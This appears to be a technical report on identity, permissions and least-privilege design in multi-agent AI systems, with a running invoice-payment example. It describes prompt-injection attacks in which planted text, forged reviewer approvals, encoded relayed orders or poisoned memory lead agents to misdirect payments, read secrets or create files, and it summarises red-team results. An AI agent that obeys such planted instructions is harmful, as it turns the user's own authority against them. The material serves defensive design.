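# Identity and privilege in multi-agent systems: declared and enforced permissions, and least-privilege design

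## Identity, privilege and enforcement: the basic concepts

A program in which several AI agents share a job needs a way to identify which agent is making a request, determine what that agent may do, and prevent it from doing anything else. Most of the computer security concepts involved are about fifty years old. Operating system designers developed them when many people began to share one large computer and needed protection from each other's errors and malice.

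In this report, an agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call to act on the world, such as one that reads a file or sends a payment. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic cycle, in which a user states a task in ordinary language and the model works through it by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing the function's name and arguments. Ordinary code around the model reads this tool call, runs the function, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. An agent can also start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its task.

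Suppose a company handles its bills with three agents. The coordinator receives a request such as "settle this week's invoices" and divides the work. The reader opens invoice files and reports the supplier, amount and account number. The payer sends the money. The developer has written a prompt for each agent, and the reader's prompt describes it as a read-only agent that must never change records or make payments. All three agents run in one process (a single running program) and use the same credential, a secret string that the company's file store and bank accept as proof of permission. The credential is a bearer token, which means it works for whoever holds it.

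The invoice team is a hypothetical example with an ordinary design. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) models common practice as a runtime in which the main agent receives one broad bearer credential, which passes unchanged to sub-agents and tools. The agent relies on its own reasoning to decide what is permissible.

### Who is asking, what it may do, and what makes the answer binding

Butler Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* distinguishes authentication from authorization, which are easily confused. Authentication establishes who made a request, and authorization determines who may perform which operations on a given object. A guard uses both to allow or refuse each request to the object. In a system of agents, the guard is the enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action. Without an enforcement point, authentication and authorization have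 no effect on what happens.

A principal is an entity (a person, an agent or a service) to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) shows how to identify one reliably, using an example in which processes can only send each other messages. If process A, whose number is 6389, sends process B the numbers 31, 45 and 9, B receives 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The operating system identifies the sender itself and adds the first number, which A cannot alter. The number doesn't need to be secret, because knowing it doesn't help anyone impersonate A.

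The invoice team has no equivalent of that first number. The three agents share a credential, so the bank can tell only that a request came from the invoice program, and the three count as one principal. The name "reader" is a role label, which describes what an agent is for, whether or not anything checks it. If an agent says in a message that it is the payer, that claim is in the part of the message that the sender writes.

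*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes enforcement as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. It also says that many widely used commercial systems of the time had no such wall and could not keep a determined user from any piece of stored information, though they often had features for preventing mistakes. Those features could make it likely that a breach was deliberate rather than accidental, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought it wrong to claim that the features provided any security. A prompt that describes an agent as read-only is similar to those features. It probably makes unintended payments rarer, but it does not block the agent's access to the bank account.

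### Four ways of recording permissions

The access matrix is a table with a row for each party that can act and a column for each thing it can act on. Each cell lists the operations open to that party on that thing. Lampson set out the idea in 1971, with "domains" as the rows and "objects" as the columns. Much later, in a table of example rules, Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, included one under which a certain Jones may pay invoice 432 on account Q34. The developer of the invoice team has roughly this matrix in mind:

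| | Invoice folder | Supplier records | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | list, delete | read, change | none |
| Reader | list, read | none | none |
| Payer | none | read | pay |

A working system also needs rules for changing the cells. In Lampson's scheme, the owner of an object can add permissions on it to any row, while other parties can copy a permission to another row only if it carries a "copy flag". The flag is meant to stop a buggy subordinate program from giving away access at random. The same worry applies to an agent that starts sub-agents.

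An access-control list stores the matrix by column. Each object carries a list naming the principals that may use it, and the guard looks up the requester on that list. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to a store clerk checking a list of credit customers. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that whoever maintains the lists must keep track of which subjects exist, which is hard when subjects come and go. In practice, such systems therefore list broad, stable principals, chiefly user accounts, rather than individual running programs. This makes it hard to give a sub-agent that exists for a minute its own entry.

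In role-based access control, principals receive permissions through roles. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) defines a role as a set of transactions that its members can perform. In a hospital, for example, the pharmacist's role includes dispensing drugs but not prescribing them. A subject can execute a transaction only if the subject has an active role, the system has authorized the subject for that role, and the transaction is assigned to that role. Roles also allow separation of duties, under which no single person may perform every step of a sensitive operation. The usual example is a payment, which one person initiates and another authorizes. The word "role" in an agent's prompt lacks the third condition, because nothing connects the word to a set of transactions.

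Capabilities store the matrix by row. Each capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants specified actions on it, and the holder presents it with each request. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to a locked door and its key. The guard can check the token without identifying the holder, which makes checking quick. But accountability is harder to establish, because the guard has no record of how the holder got the token. A holder can also pass a capability on, and may narrow it first, a step called attenuation.

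Lists and capabilities can both record the same matrix, but Miller and colleagues reject the common view that this makes them equivalent. The matrix shows permissions at one moment, while the two methods differ in how permissions move and how a program refers to things. With lists, a program names a file and the system separately checks whether the program may use it. With the strongest kind of capability, the reference to the file is itself the permission, so a program cannot name a file it has no right to use. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved formally, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

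### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which recur throughout the work on agents. Least privilege holds that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. In the invoice team, all three agents can send payments, so investigators have to examine all three when a payment is misdirected.

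Complete mediation requires the guard to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which bears directly on shared credentials. They were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed since.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that denies permission tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose the developer adds a refund tool to the invoice program. If the reader has a list of what it may do, it does not get the new tool unless someone adds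 it. With a list of what it may not do, the reader has the tool until someone remembers to prohibit it.

Saltzer and Schroeder meant the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves careful review.

### The confused deputy

A system can check every request and still allow one it should refuse. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code) was stored in a directory called SYSX and collected statistics on its own use in a file there named STAT. To make this possible, the operators had given the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records in a file named BILL. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who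 had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and explains why each was inadequate. The compiler could refuse any output file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and each new sensitive file would require another change to the compiler. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they required fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

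According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the licence and the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one a given request relied on. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The system at Tymshare correctly established that the compiler was allowed to write to BILL, but did not check whether the user was. Limiting the licence to STAT, the one file the compiler needed, would have protected BILL but left STAT exposed, since a user could have named STAT as the destination instead.

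Ambient authority made the accident possible. A program has ambient authority when it gets permission merely by running in a certain account or session, without presenting anything for the particular action. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. The compiler asked to open a file by name, and the system applied whatever authority the compiler had. Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities. The compiler would hold one for STAT and use it only for statistics, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for that file and so could not give one to the compiler.

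The invoice team's shared credential is also ambient authority, because code in the process attaches it to every call, regardless of which agent produced the call or why.

### What the declaration allows and what the system allows

Let D be the set of actions that an agent's declaration allows, where a declaration is any statement of limits or grants in a prompt, manifest, annotation or document. Let E be the set of actions that the surrounding system lets the agent perform, whatever the model outputs. The members of D are declared permissions and the members of E are enforced permissions. For the reader in the invoice team they come out as follows:

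| Action | In D | In E |
|---|---|---|
| List the invoices | yes | yes |
| Read an invoice | yes | yes |
| Report to the coordinator | yes | yes |
| Delete an invoice | no | yes |
| Change a supplier's account number | no | yes |
| Send a payment | no | yes |
| Start a sub-agent | no | yes |

The last four actions are in E but not in D (E \ D). They are prohibited, but nothing enforces the prohibition. E is this large because the process has one set of tools, and its code runs any well-formed call with the shared credential. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. *When Child Inherits* (2026), which models how agents start sub-agents and give them roles, also examines the gap between the intended authorization policy and the actual implementation.

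The opposite mismatch, D \ E, contains actions that the declaration allows but the system blocks, and it tends not to last. Lampson notes that too little access stops people from working and is noticed at once, while too much goes undetected until an audit or an obvious attack. A team that has run for a year without complaints has therefore learned very little about its E \ D.

Making E equal to D would enforce the limits stated in the reader's prompt, but two problems could remain. D may itself be broader than the task requires, which is over-privilege. E also covers only the agent's own actions, so it is narrower than the agent's realized authority, which is the set of outcomes it can bring about by any route, including through other agents.

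### Instructions and data in one channel

A user of Hardy's compiler could choose the file name but could not make the compiler do a different job. With a language model, any text it reads can change what it tries to do, because the developer's prompt, the user's request and the contents of every file it opens all arrive through one channel. Operating systems have long defended against the equivalent problem in memory by marking a region as writable or executable, but not both, so that an attacker cannot simply plant code where a program expects data and have it run. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the corresponding methods for models, such as training them to rank a developer's instructions above text returned by a tool, are best-effort heuristics that attackers have already bypassed.

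Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that its model follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose an invoice contains a line in small print stating that the supplier's account has changed and that the system processing the document should update the record and pay the balance today. If the reader's model follows the line, it makes one call to change the account number and another to send a payment. The code runs both calls because they are in E \ D.

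Training a model never to take direction from what it reads would make it less useful as an agent. An agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation and finds its next step on a web page, and Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as the same mechanism that prompt injection exploits. Even perfect obedience to the right instructions would not be enough, since any model that acts on data must let the data influence its output. They also object to relying on the model as its own guard. If the guard refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker can keep searching for the 1% it allows.

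A check outside the model, by contrast, does not depend on what the model has read. Suppose the developer adds one that reduces the reader's E to its D. The small print can no longer cause the reader to send a payment, but it can still cause the reader to report the wrong account number. The coordinator passes that number to the payer, which is permitted to send money and sends it to the attacker. Lampson called programs in the payer's position "good but gullible" and noted that bad instructions can cascade through several levels of them. The payer is a confused deputy, and the reader's realized authority still includes a misdirected payment.

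## Role labels on agents and what checks them

In the invoice team, only a sentence in the prompt makes the reader read-only. Developers usually build such a team with an agent framework, a software library that assembles each agent's prompt, sends it to the model and runs the tool calls that come back. How far a role label limits an agent depends mainly on what the framework does with the label between reading the configuration file and running a tool call.

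### From configuration to tool call

CrewAI is a framework for building teams of agents. Its *Agents* documentation page lists three text fields that every agent must have: role, goal and backstory. These fields go into the prompt and so "shape the agent's behavior." Tools go in a separate, optional field. A developer could name an agent "Auditor", describe it as never touching the accounts and attach a payment tool, and nothing in the format would connect the description to the tool.

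Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a similar split in the company's kit for building agents on its Claude models. Each sub-agent has a prompt, a description that helps the main agent choose when to use it, and an optional list of tools. The list limits what the sub-agent can do, because any tool not on it is absent from the sub-agent's session. If the developer omits the list, the sub-agent gets every tool available to sub-agents. Anthropic's example of a read-only code reviewer lists three tools for reading and searching files. If the developer deleted that line, the agent would keep its name, description and prompt but could also edit files.

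Anthropic distinguishes between instructions and enforced limits in its advice on models that start too many sub-agents. A developer can instruct the model not to do this, but that "only steers Claude", so Anthropic advises also setting numerical limits, which the software enforces. By default, sub-agents can nest up to three layers deep, and up to twenty can run at once.

The later steps happen in the framework's own code. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, traced them in the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, of LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. Together with the documentation above, the audit gives this picture of a typical path:

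| Step | What happens | What the code checks by default |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The developer writes a name, role and description | Nothing about their meaning |
| Prompt | The framework copies that text into the prompt | Nothing |
| Tool list | The framework shows the model the attached tools | Nothing, though the list limits later calls |
| Tool call | The model outputs a tool name and arguments | Nothing |
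| Lookup | The framework looks for a tool with that name | Whether the tool is on the list |
| Validation | The framework compares the arguments with the tool's declared format | Whether the arguments have the right form |
| Execution | The tool runs with the program's credentials | Whatever the outside service checks |

The role text has no part in the last three steps. In the older LangChain design, a parser turns the model's output into a tool name and an input, and a dispatcher finds the name in a table and runs the tool. LangGraph and LlamaIndex work similarly. Validation can reject an amount that is not a number, but it cannot detect whether an account number belongs to a supplier or a thief. If a LlamaIndex agent calls a tool it lacks, the framework returns a "not found" message to the model, as it would for a misspelled tool name, and raises no alarm.

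Stripe's toolkit also limits agents to a fixed list of permitted actions and to the scope of the Stripe key the developer supplies. Within those limits, its public code passes on whatever amount, currency and customer the model chose. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this gap on LangChain with a scripted output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account in a mock payment system. LangChain's normal dispatch ran the call, and a companion test on LlamaIndex gave the same result.

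These frameworks control which tools are available to an agent, a control that Mellafe Zuvic calls "capability gating". "Capability" here means an available tool, not an unforgeable token. The frameworks lack per-call authorization, which decides whether an agent may make a specific call with specific values. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between tool availability and authorization. It adds that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to read a document is not automatically allowed to send it to anyone.

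### Why frameworks leave the check to the developer

Framework companies mostly describe authorization as the application developer's job. Microsoft calls the security of agents built on its Agent Framework a "shared responsibility", in which the framework supplies the building blocks and developers validate inputs and configure tools. LangChain's security policy advises developers to limit permissions to what the application needs, for example with read-only credentials or a container that isolates the program. CrewAI lets developers register a function that runs before each tool call and can block it, but they have to write the function themselves.

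A fair argument for this arrangement is that a framework's maintainers cannot know that a company's "reader" must not pay invoices, or which accounts belong to its suppliers. But a developer who adds no checks still gets a working team of agents, with role descriptions that look like restrictions.

The check is harder to add when agents share a process. Agents in one program are usually objects in its memory and, as in the invoice team, share its credentials. CrewAI's *Fingerprinting* describes a unique identifier that each agent receives automatically and nobody can override by hand. The fingerprint resembles the process number in Lampson's message system, but its documented uses are things like auditing and tracking, not deciding whether a call may run. An outside service such as a bank also has no reason to recognize the fingerprint.

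Convenience probably matters too, because a sub-agent that inherits every tool works immediately, while one that starts with none fails until somebody lists the tools it needs. Letting sub-agents inherit tools by default, as Anthropic does, doesn't fit the principle of fail-safe defaults. CrewAI follows that principle by starting with an empty tool list and preventing agents from delegating tasks unless the developer allows it.

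According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), either the model decides whether a tool call should run, based on its training, or the application decides through improvised checks on the input. The paper cites an industry survey in which 27.2% of engineering teams had replaced their framework's authorization features with custom, hard-coded logic.

### A test of four frameworks against a hijacked model

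Panduranga Dantuluri and Jyotirmoy Sundi, who wrote *Delegation Without Trust*, assume the worst about the model. In their test, an attacker controls everything it outputs, and a well-governed system must still keep the agent within the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. They consider four threats:

- An attacker turns an agent into a confused deputy.
- An attacker steals a bearer token and uses it from somewhere else.
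- Injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not require.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its task needs.

From these they derive eight requirements, R1 to R8, and score the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and Microsoft's AutoGen, and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tool servers.

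| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| R1: authority at every step traces back to a grant by a person | absent | partial |
| R2: each delegation can only narrow authority | absent | absent |
| R3: a credential works only for the program that received it | absent | partial |
| R4: credentials expire quickly | absent | provided |
| R5: keys and secrets change automatically | absent | partial |
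| R6: a withdrawn permission stops working promptly | absent | partial |
| R7: a tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain of delegation | absent | absent |
| R8: infrastructure outside the model makes each decision | absent | partial |

The three frameworks were also found vulnerable to all four threats. MCP did slightly better because its rules tie each token to a particular server, which partly protects against stolen tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi consider R8 the most important, because a model that controls access will grant it if hijacked.

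The kind of evidence differs between rows. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a real LangGraph workflow, with a script in place of the model, and checked whether the tool component executed the hostile calls. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the specification. They also attacked a baseline system they had built with none of the eight protections. As expected, it failed against all four threats.

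Both work for VotalAI, which sells an agent security product called LLM Shield, and they describe it as meeting all eight requirements. A list of requirements that matches a vendor's product deserves some suspicion, and so does the scoring. The three frameworks get no credit under R8 for their tool lists, although ordinary code enforces those lists whatever the model outputs. The marks for MCP are also inconsistent. In a separate comparison of identity standards in the same paper, MCP gets no credit for R5 and R6 and partial credit for R7, the reverse of the marks above.

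The central finding holds despite these objections. Mellafe Zuvic independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph by a different method. The finding is modest, because none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system. Dantuluri and Sundi went on to build an authorization broker that meets the unmet requirements.

### Twelve attacks on working teams

Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, attacked working systems running a live model. They built equivalent tasks in LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, an open-source system for running persistent agents, and used gpt-4o-mini in all of them. An attack counted as successful only if the unauthorized effect occurred, not if the model merely proposed a forbidden command.

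| Experiment | What the attacker tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Get an agent to open a secret file, through the user's request | Three of four phrasings failed everywhere. The fourth worked in all but AutoGen, though no agent revealed the secret |
| E2 | The same, through a document the agent reads | Same as E1 |
| E3 | Have an agent read, encode and write out a secret during a summarizing task | All four systems allowed the secret file to be read |
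| E4 | Run shell commands that delete a folder | No deletion. LangChain's agent tried, and an approval step stopped it |
| E5 | Send an encoded instruction through a restricted agent to a privileged one | Worked in three systems and partly in LangChain |
| E6 | Redirect a file link after the system had checked it | Worked in all four |
| E7 | Reach a file outside the permitted folder through a crafted path | Failed in all four |
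| E8 | Send a remote-control command through a planning agent | The command reached the privileged agent, and a detector blocked it |
| E9 | Plant false claims in a conversation | Agents repeated them in 66.9% to 92.8% of responses |
| E10 | Plant false records in long-term memory | Agents repeated them in 45.1% to 49.3% of responses |
| E11 | Insert a delegated order into a message between agents | Worked in all four without a check, in none with one |
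| E12 | Forge a reviewer's approval | Worked in all four without a check, in none with one |

The forged approval in E12 is the clearest test of a role label. The agent team included an executor that could create files and was instructed to act on requests approved by a trusted reviewer. An outside attacker sent the executor a message with a fake approval, including a request number and an authorization level, and told it to skip verification. In all four frameworks, the executor accepted the claim and created a harmless marker file. It had only the message text to judge by, and any sender could have written that the reviewer had approved the request.

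In the protected version of E12, a reviewer component evaluated each request and wrote a structured record of the approved action, the output file and the request number. A coordinator compared those fields with the request before letting the executor run. The forged message failed because it had no matching record, while legitimate reviewer requests still went through. The coordinator now took approval from a component the attacker could not write to, and ignored the message's description of itself.

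In E11, a request gains authority as agents pass it along. The attacker hid an order in a project summary, with an action, a target file, a justification and a claim of administrative authority. An upstream agent extracted these into a structured handoff, as it would for a genuine task, and passed it to a downstream agent that could read protected files. By then the order looked like an ordinary internal request, and the downstream agent opened the secret file and put its contents in the final report. Before building the handoff, the protected version checked whether the originating agent was allowed to delegate such a task. If it was not, the check removed the action and the file path, and the downstream agent either lost the file-reading tool or was replaced by an agent that never had it.

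In E5, a correctly enforced tool list did not stop an agent from causing a file to be created. The decoder agent translated text out of Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits. It had no tools for files or commands, so its declared and enforced permissions matched. But the system automatically sent its output to an executor that could create files. The decoded text contained an instruction to create one, and the executor did so in LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. LangChain's executor also called the tool, but a decoding error changed the file's name. The decoder's realized authority therefore included creating files. The reader in the invoice team also affects payments through what it tells the payer.

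E8 had the same structure, with a planner that could only read maintenance requests and an executor that could run shell commands. The planner wrote a command for a reverse shell, which gives an outsider control of the machine, and passed it to the executor. A detector recognized the pattern and blocked it. In a milder variant, the request vaguely mentioned a remote maintenance session, and the executor ran an ordinary remote-login command in a simulated shell. The detector looked for dangerous commands and did not check whether anyone had authorized a remote session.

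The checks in E3 and E6 looked sufficient but had different weaknesses. In E3, each tool was legitimate on its own, but nothing tied its use to the summarizing task. In E6, the system checked a file link, the attacker then pointed the link at a private file, and the system relied on the earlier check and read that file. Saltzer and Schroeder caution about reusing old results in this way. The crafted path in E7 failed because the systems either resolved the full path and confirmed that it stayed inside the permitted folder, or ran the agent in an isolated environment.

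Lazer and colleagues included E9 and E10, which did not break any access rule, because a false claim in memory can influence later decisions without any forbidden tool call. In E9, no agent repeated the false claims when the researchers had not planted them. In E10, the search component retrieved planted records for 82.3% of queries, and agents repeated the claims about half that often. OpenClaw repeated them least often, but it also gave the fewest correct answers from clean records (24.1%).

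It is uncertain how far the failures generalize. The model, gpt-4o-mini, dates from 2024 and appears unusually easy to mislead. In a 27-model comparison that Mellafe Zuvic reports, it attempted the unauthorized action in every trial in which the attacker presented that action as part of the user's task. Fifteen flagship models did so in 18.9% of such trials on average, and one of them never did. A stronger model might well have refused the forged approval. Outside the memory experiments, Lazer and colleagues report only one outcome per framework and no success rates, so their results don't show how often an attack would work.

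The comparison between vulnerable and protected versions is more durable. With the same model in both versions, every framework failed E11 and E12 without a check and passed with one. The researchers wrote much of that protection themselves, using middleware in LangChain, fixed routing in LangGraph, a supervising agent in AutoGen and configured tool restrictions in OpenClaw. The results therefore apply to those applications, and installing the same frameworks does not provide the protection by itself.

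### Measuring what a role can bring about

A tool list names the functions an agent can call, but E5 shows that an agent can do more than its list indicates. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents can do by fixing a set of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and checking which groups of principals can bring about each one.

The central concept is the minimal sufficient coalition. A group of principals is sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let its members achieve the outcome without anyone else. A sufficient group is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants to compensate a client. If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition can compensate the client. If the case handler can pay directly, the minimal coalition is the case handler alone.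 If the case handler can only request the payment and a reviewer must approve it, the minimal coalition is both of them.

Agents come and go while a system runs, so the method collects minimal coalitions from every state that a given configuration allows. Let N be the number of outcomes in the set. For an outcome x, let m(x) be the size of the smallest coalition that can achieve it, and for a principal p, let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes p. There are three measures:

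- System Authority is the share of the N outcomes that at least one coalition can achieve.
- Authority Separation is the average of m(x) over the achievable outcomes.
- Principal Authority is (1/N) × Σ 1/d(p, x), summed over all N outcomes, where an outcome that p cannot help achieve adds zero.

A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 for one that needs one partner, and 1/3 for one that needs two partners. It scores 0 for joining a group that could have achieved the outcome without it.

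Chen and colleagues applied this to 599 outcomes and three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, in 13 configurations. They read the source code of fixed versions, and confirmed in controlled environments that the operations worked. In Codex's Ask mode, which seeks the user's approval for some actions, the assistant can achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user. Two are out of reach. The assistant's Principal Authority is therefore

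(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

and the user's is (279/2) / 599 = 0.233. System Authority is 597/599, or 0.997, and Authority Separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or 1.467.

| Configuration | One principal suffices | Two needed | Three needed | Not achievable | System Authority | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
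| OpenCode Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo with Model Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |

In "Full Access" mode, Codex can produce two outcomes that it couldn't before, changing a password and activating a group, which is far fewer than the name suggests. The larger effect is that it no longer needs anyone's approval for the 279 outcomes that previously required it.

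OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a mode called Plan, meant for working out changes before making them. OpenCode's Plan agent cannot use the ordinary file-editing tool, but it keeps the shell, which can also change files. It can also start a sub-agent with the Build settings, which include the editing tool. As a result, Plan can achieve the same 537 outcomes as Build, and in each case a single agent is enough. Gemini's Plan removes the shell tool from the list that the program checks when it runs a call, and it can achieve only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in Gemini's other modes.

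The pattern extends to OpenCode's sub-agents, whose roles differ on paper:

| OpenCode agent | Editing tool | Shell | Can start further agents | Outcomes achievable alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | yes | yes | yes | 537 |
| Plan | no | yes | yes | 537 |
| General sub-agent | yes | yes | no | 537 |
| Explore sub-agent | no | yes | no | 537 |
| Build sub-agent | yes | yes | no | 537 |
| Plan sub-agent | no | yes | no | 537 |

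The Explore agent's job is to look around a codebase. It is the only one of the six agents whose file-reading tool opens a project's .env file, which often holds passwords and keys, without asking the user first.

The size of the contrast between the two Plan modes depends partly on which outcomes are counted. Many of the 599 are things that command-line programs do, such as comparing two files or printing one in reverse order, and all count equally. If the list had fewer of these, removing the shell would eliminate fewer outcomes. OpenCode's Build and Plan are equal on each outcome, so that finding depends less on the choice of outcomes. The finding also applies to developers who use tool lists elsewhere. For example, one of Anthropic's suggested combinations gives a test-running agent a shell and two tools for reading and searching. That agent has no editing tool, but it can probably edit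 files through the shell unless something else restricts the shell.

A permission setting called "read-only" can still allow changes. Codex's Auto mode replaces the user's approval with that of a second model, called Guardian, which inspects requests under a read-only permission profile. Chen and colleagues found that Guardian could achieve 134 outcomes by itself. Of these, 104 were ordinary reads, but 27 changed something other than a file's contents, such as the settings of a terminal or the state of an open database transaction. The profile restricted file writes but left those other resources within reach.

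### Adding an agent and adding a check

Developers often add a "reviewer" or "approver" to a team as a safeguard. Chen and colleagues distinguish two possible effects. In authority replication, the new agent can achieve an outcome by itself, as the existing one already could. In authority separation, the outcome needs both. For a single outcome the scores are:

| Design | Minimal coalitions | Scores | Principals needed |
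|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A acts alone | {A} | A: 1 | 1 |
| Agent B can also act alone | {A}, {B} | A: 1, B: 1 | 1 |
| Reviewer R must approve | {A, R} | A: 1/2, R: 1/2 | 2 |

Replication leaves A's score unchanged, because giving another agent the same permissions does not reduce what A can do. In Codex, the sub-agents that inherit the main assistant's permissions each score 0.764 in Ask mode, the same as the assistant, however many there are. Gemini's Model Review is an example of separation. It puts a reviewing model in the path of most actions in Yolo mode, where the assistant otherwise needs almost no user approval. The assistant's score falls from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer scores 0.450.

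In the invoice team, each of the three agents can send a payment alone, so the minimal coalitions are {coordinator}, {reader} and {payer}. If the developer adds an agent called "approver" to the same process with the same credential, the team has a fourth agent that can pay. Only a check that blocks every payment lacking the approver's consent would make the approver necessary. In the vulnerable version of Lazer and colleagues' forged-approval case, the executor could likewise create the file without the reviewer, so the reviewer was not in the minimal coalition.

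The scores do not measure the quality of the review. Chen and colleagues supplied the approvals as inputs when they tested each path, and they count a reviewer as a full participant regardless of how carefully it examines requests. They acknowledge that people accept most permission prompts. A score of two principals per outcome therefore guarantees that a second party had to agree, but that party may agree to nearly everything.

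## Permission declarations shipped with tools and skills

The invoice team's developer writes the team's role labels and can at least compare them with the program. Agents also load components written by strangers, which often include statements about what they do or which tools they use. An agent skill can have an allowed-tools field, and a tool on a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can have annotations such as destructiveHint. Neither restricts what the component can do, though both resemble permissions.

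### The allowed-tools field

An agent skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads and acts on with its session's permissions. Its main file, SKILL.md, begins with a block of settings called frontmatter. The optional allowed-tools setting lists tools, as in "Bash(git:*) Read", which covers the file-reading tool and shell commands that start with "git". The Agent Skills specification describes the listed tools as pre-approved and marks the setting as experimental. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified", citing this setting as an example.

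According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user during the turn that invokes the skill. This permission ends when the user sends another message. Every other tool remains callable under the user's ordinary permission settings. Suppose the invoice company installs a skill for summarizing invoices that lists only the file-reading tool. The list only lets the agent read files without asking. An agent following the skill's instructions can still call the payment tool, even though the skill looks read-only.

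The field can therefore give an agent more authority. If an action needs the user's approval, its minimal coalition is the agent and the user. A skill's author can remove the user from that coalition by listing the tool, which lets the agent act alone. Claude Code applies the field even when it runs non-interactively in a folder the user has never marked as trusted, so Anthropic advises users to review the lists in a repository's skills first. An organization can also make Claude Code ignore these lists.

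Claude Code has another field, disallowed-tools, that removes tools while a skill is active. The common specification's six fields include one for granting tools but none for withholding them. The tool list in Anthropic's sub-agent format looks much like allowed-tools but, unlike that field, limits which tools the sub-agent can use. A developer who knows one format could easily misread the other.

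### MCP annotations

MCP annotations describe a tool's behavior through four yes-or-no hints, which a server's author can supply or omit:

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add? | yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | no |
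| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside entities? | yes |

The default values describe the worst case, in keeping with the principle of fail-safe defaults. The hints were controversial from the start. A blog post on their history (Model Context Protocol, 2026) quotes an objection by Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, who wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

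Hints from an unknown server are a reasonable basis for adding a check, but not for removing one. A false warning only makes the user answer an unnecessary prompt, whereas a false readOnlyHint may lead the client to skip the prompt while the server deletes files.

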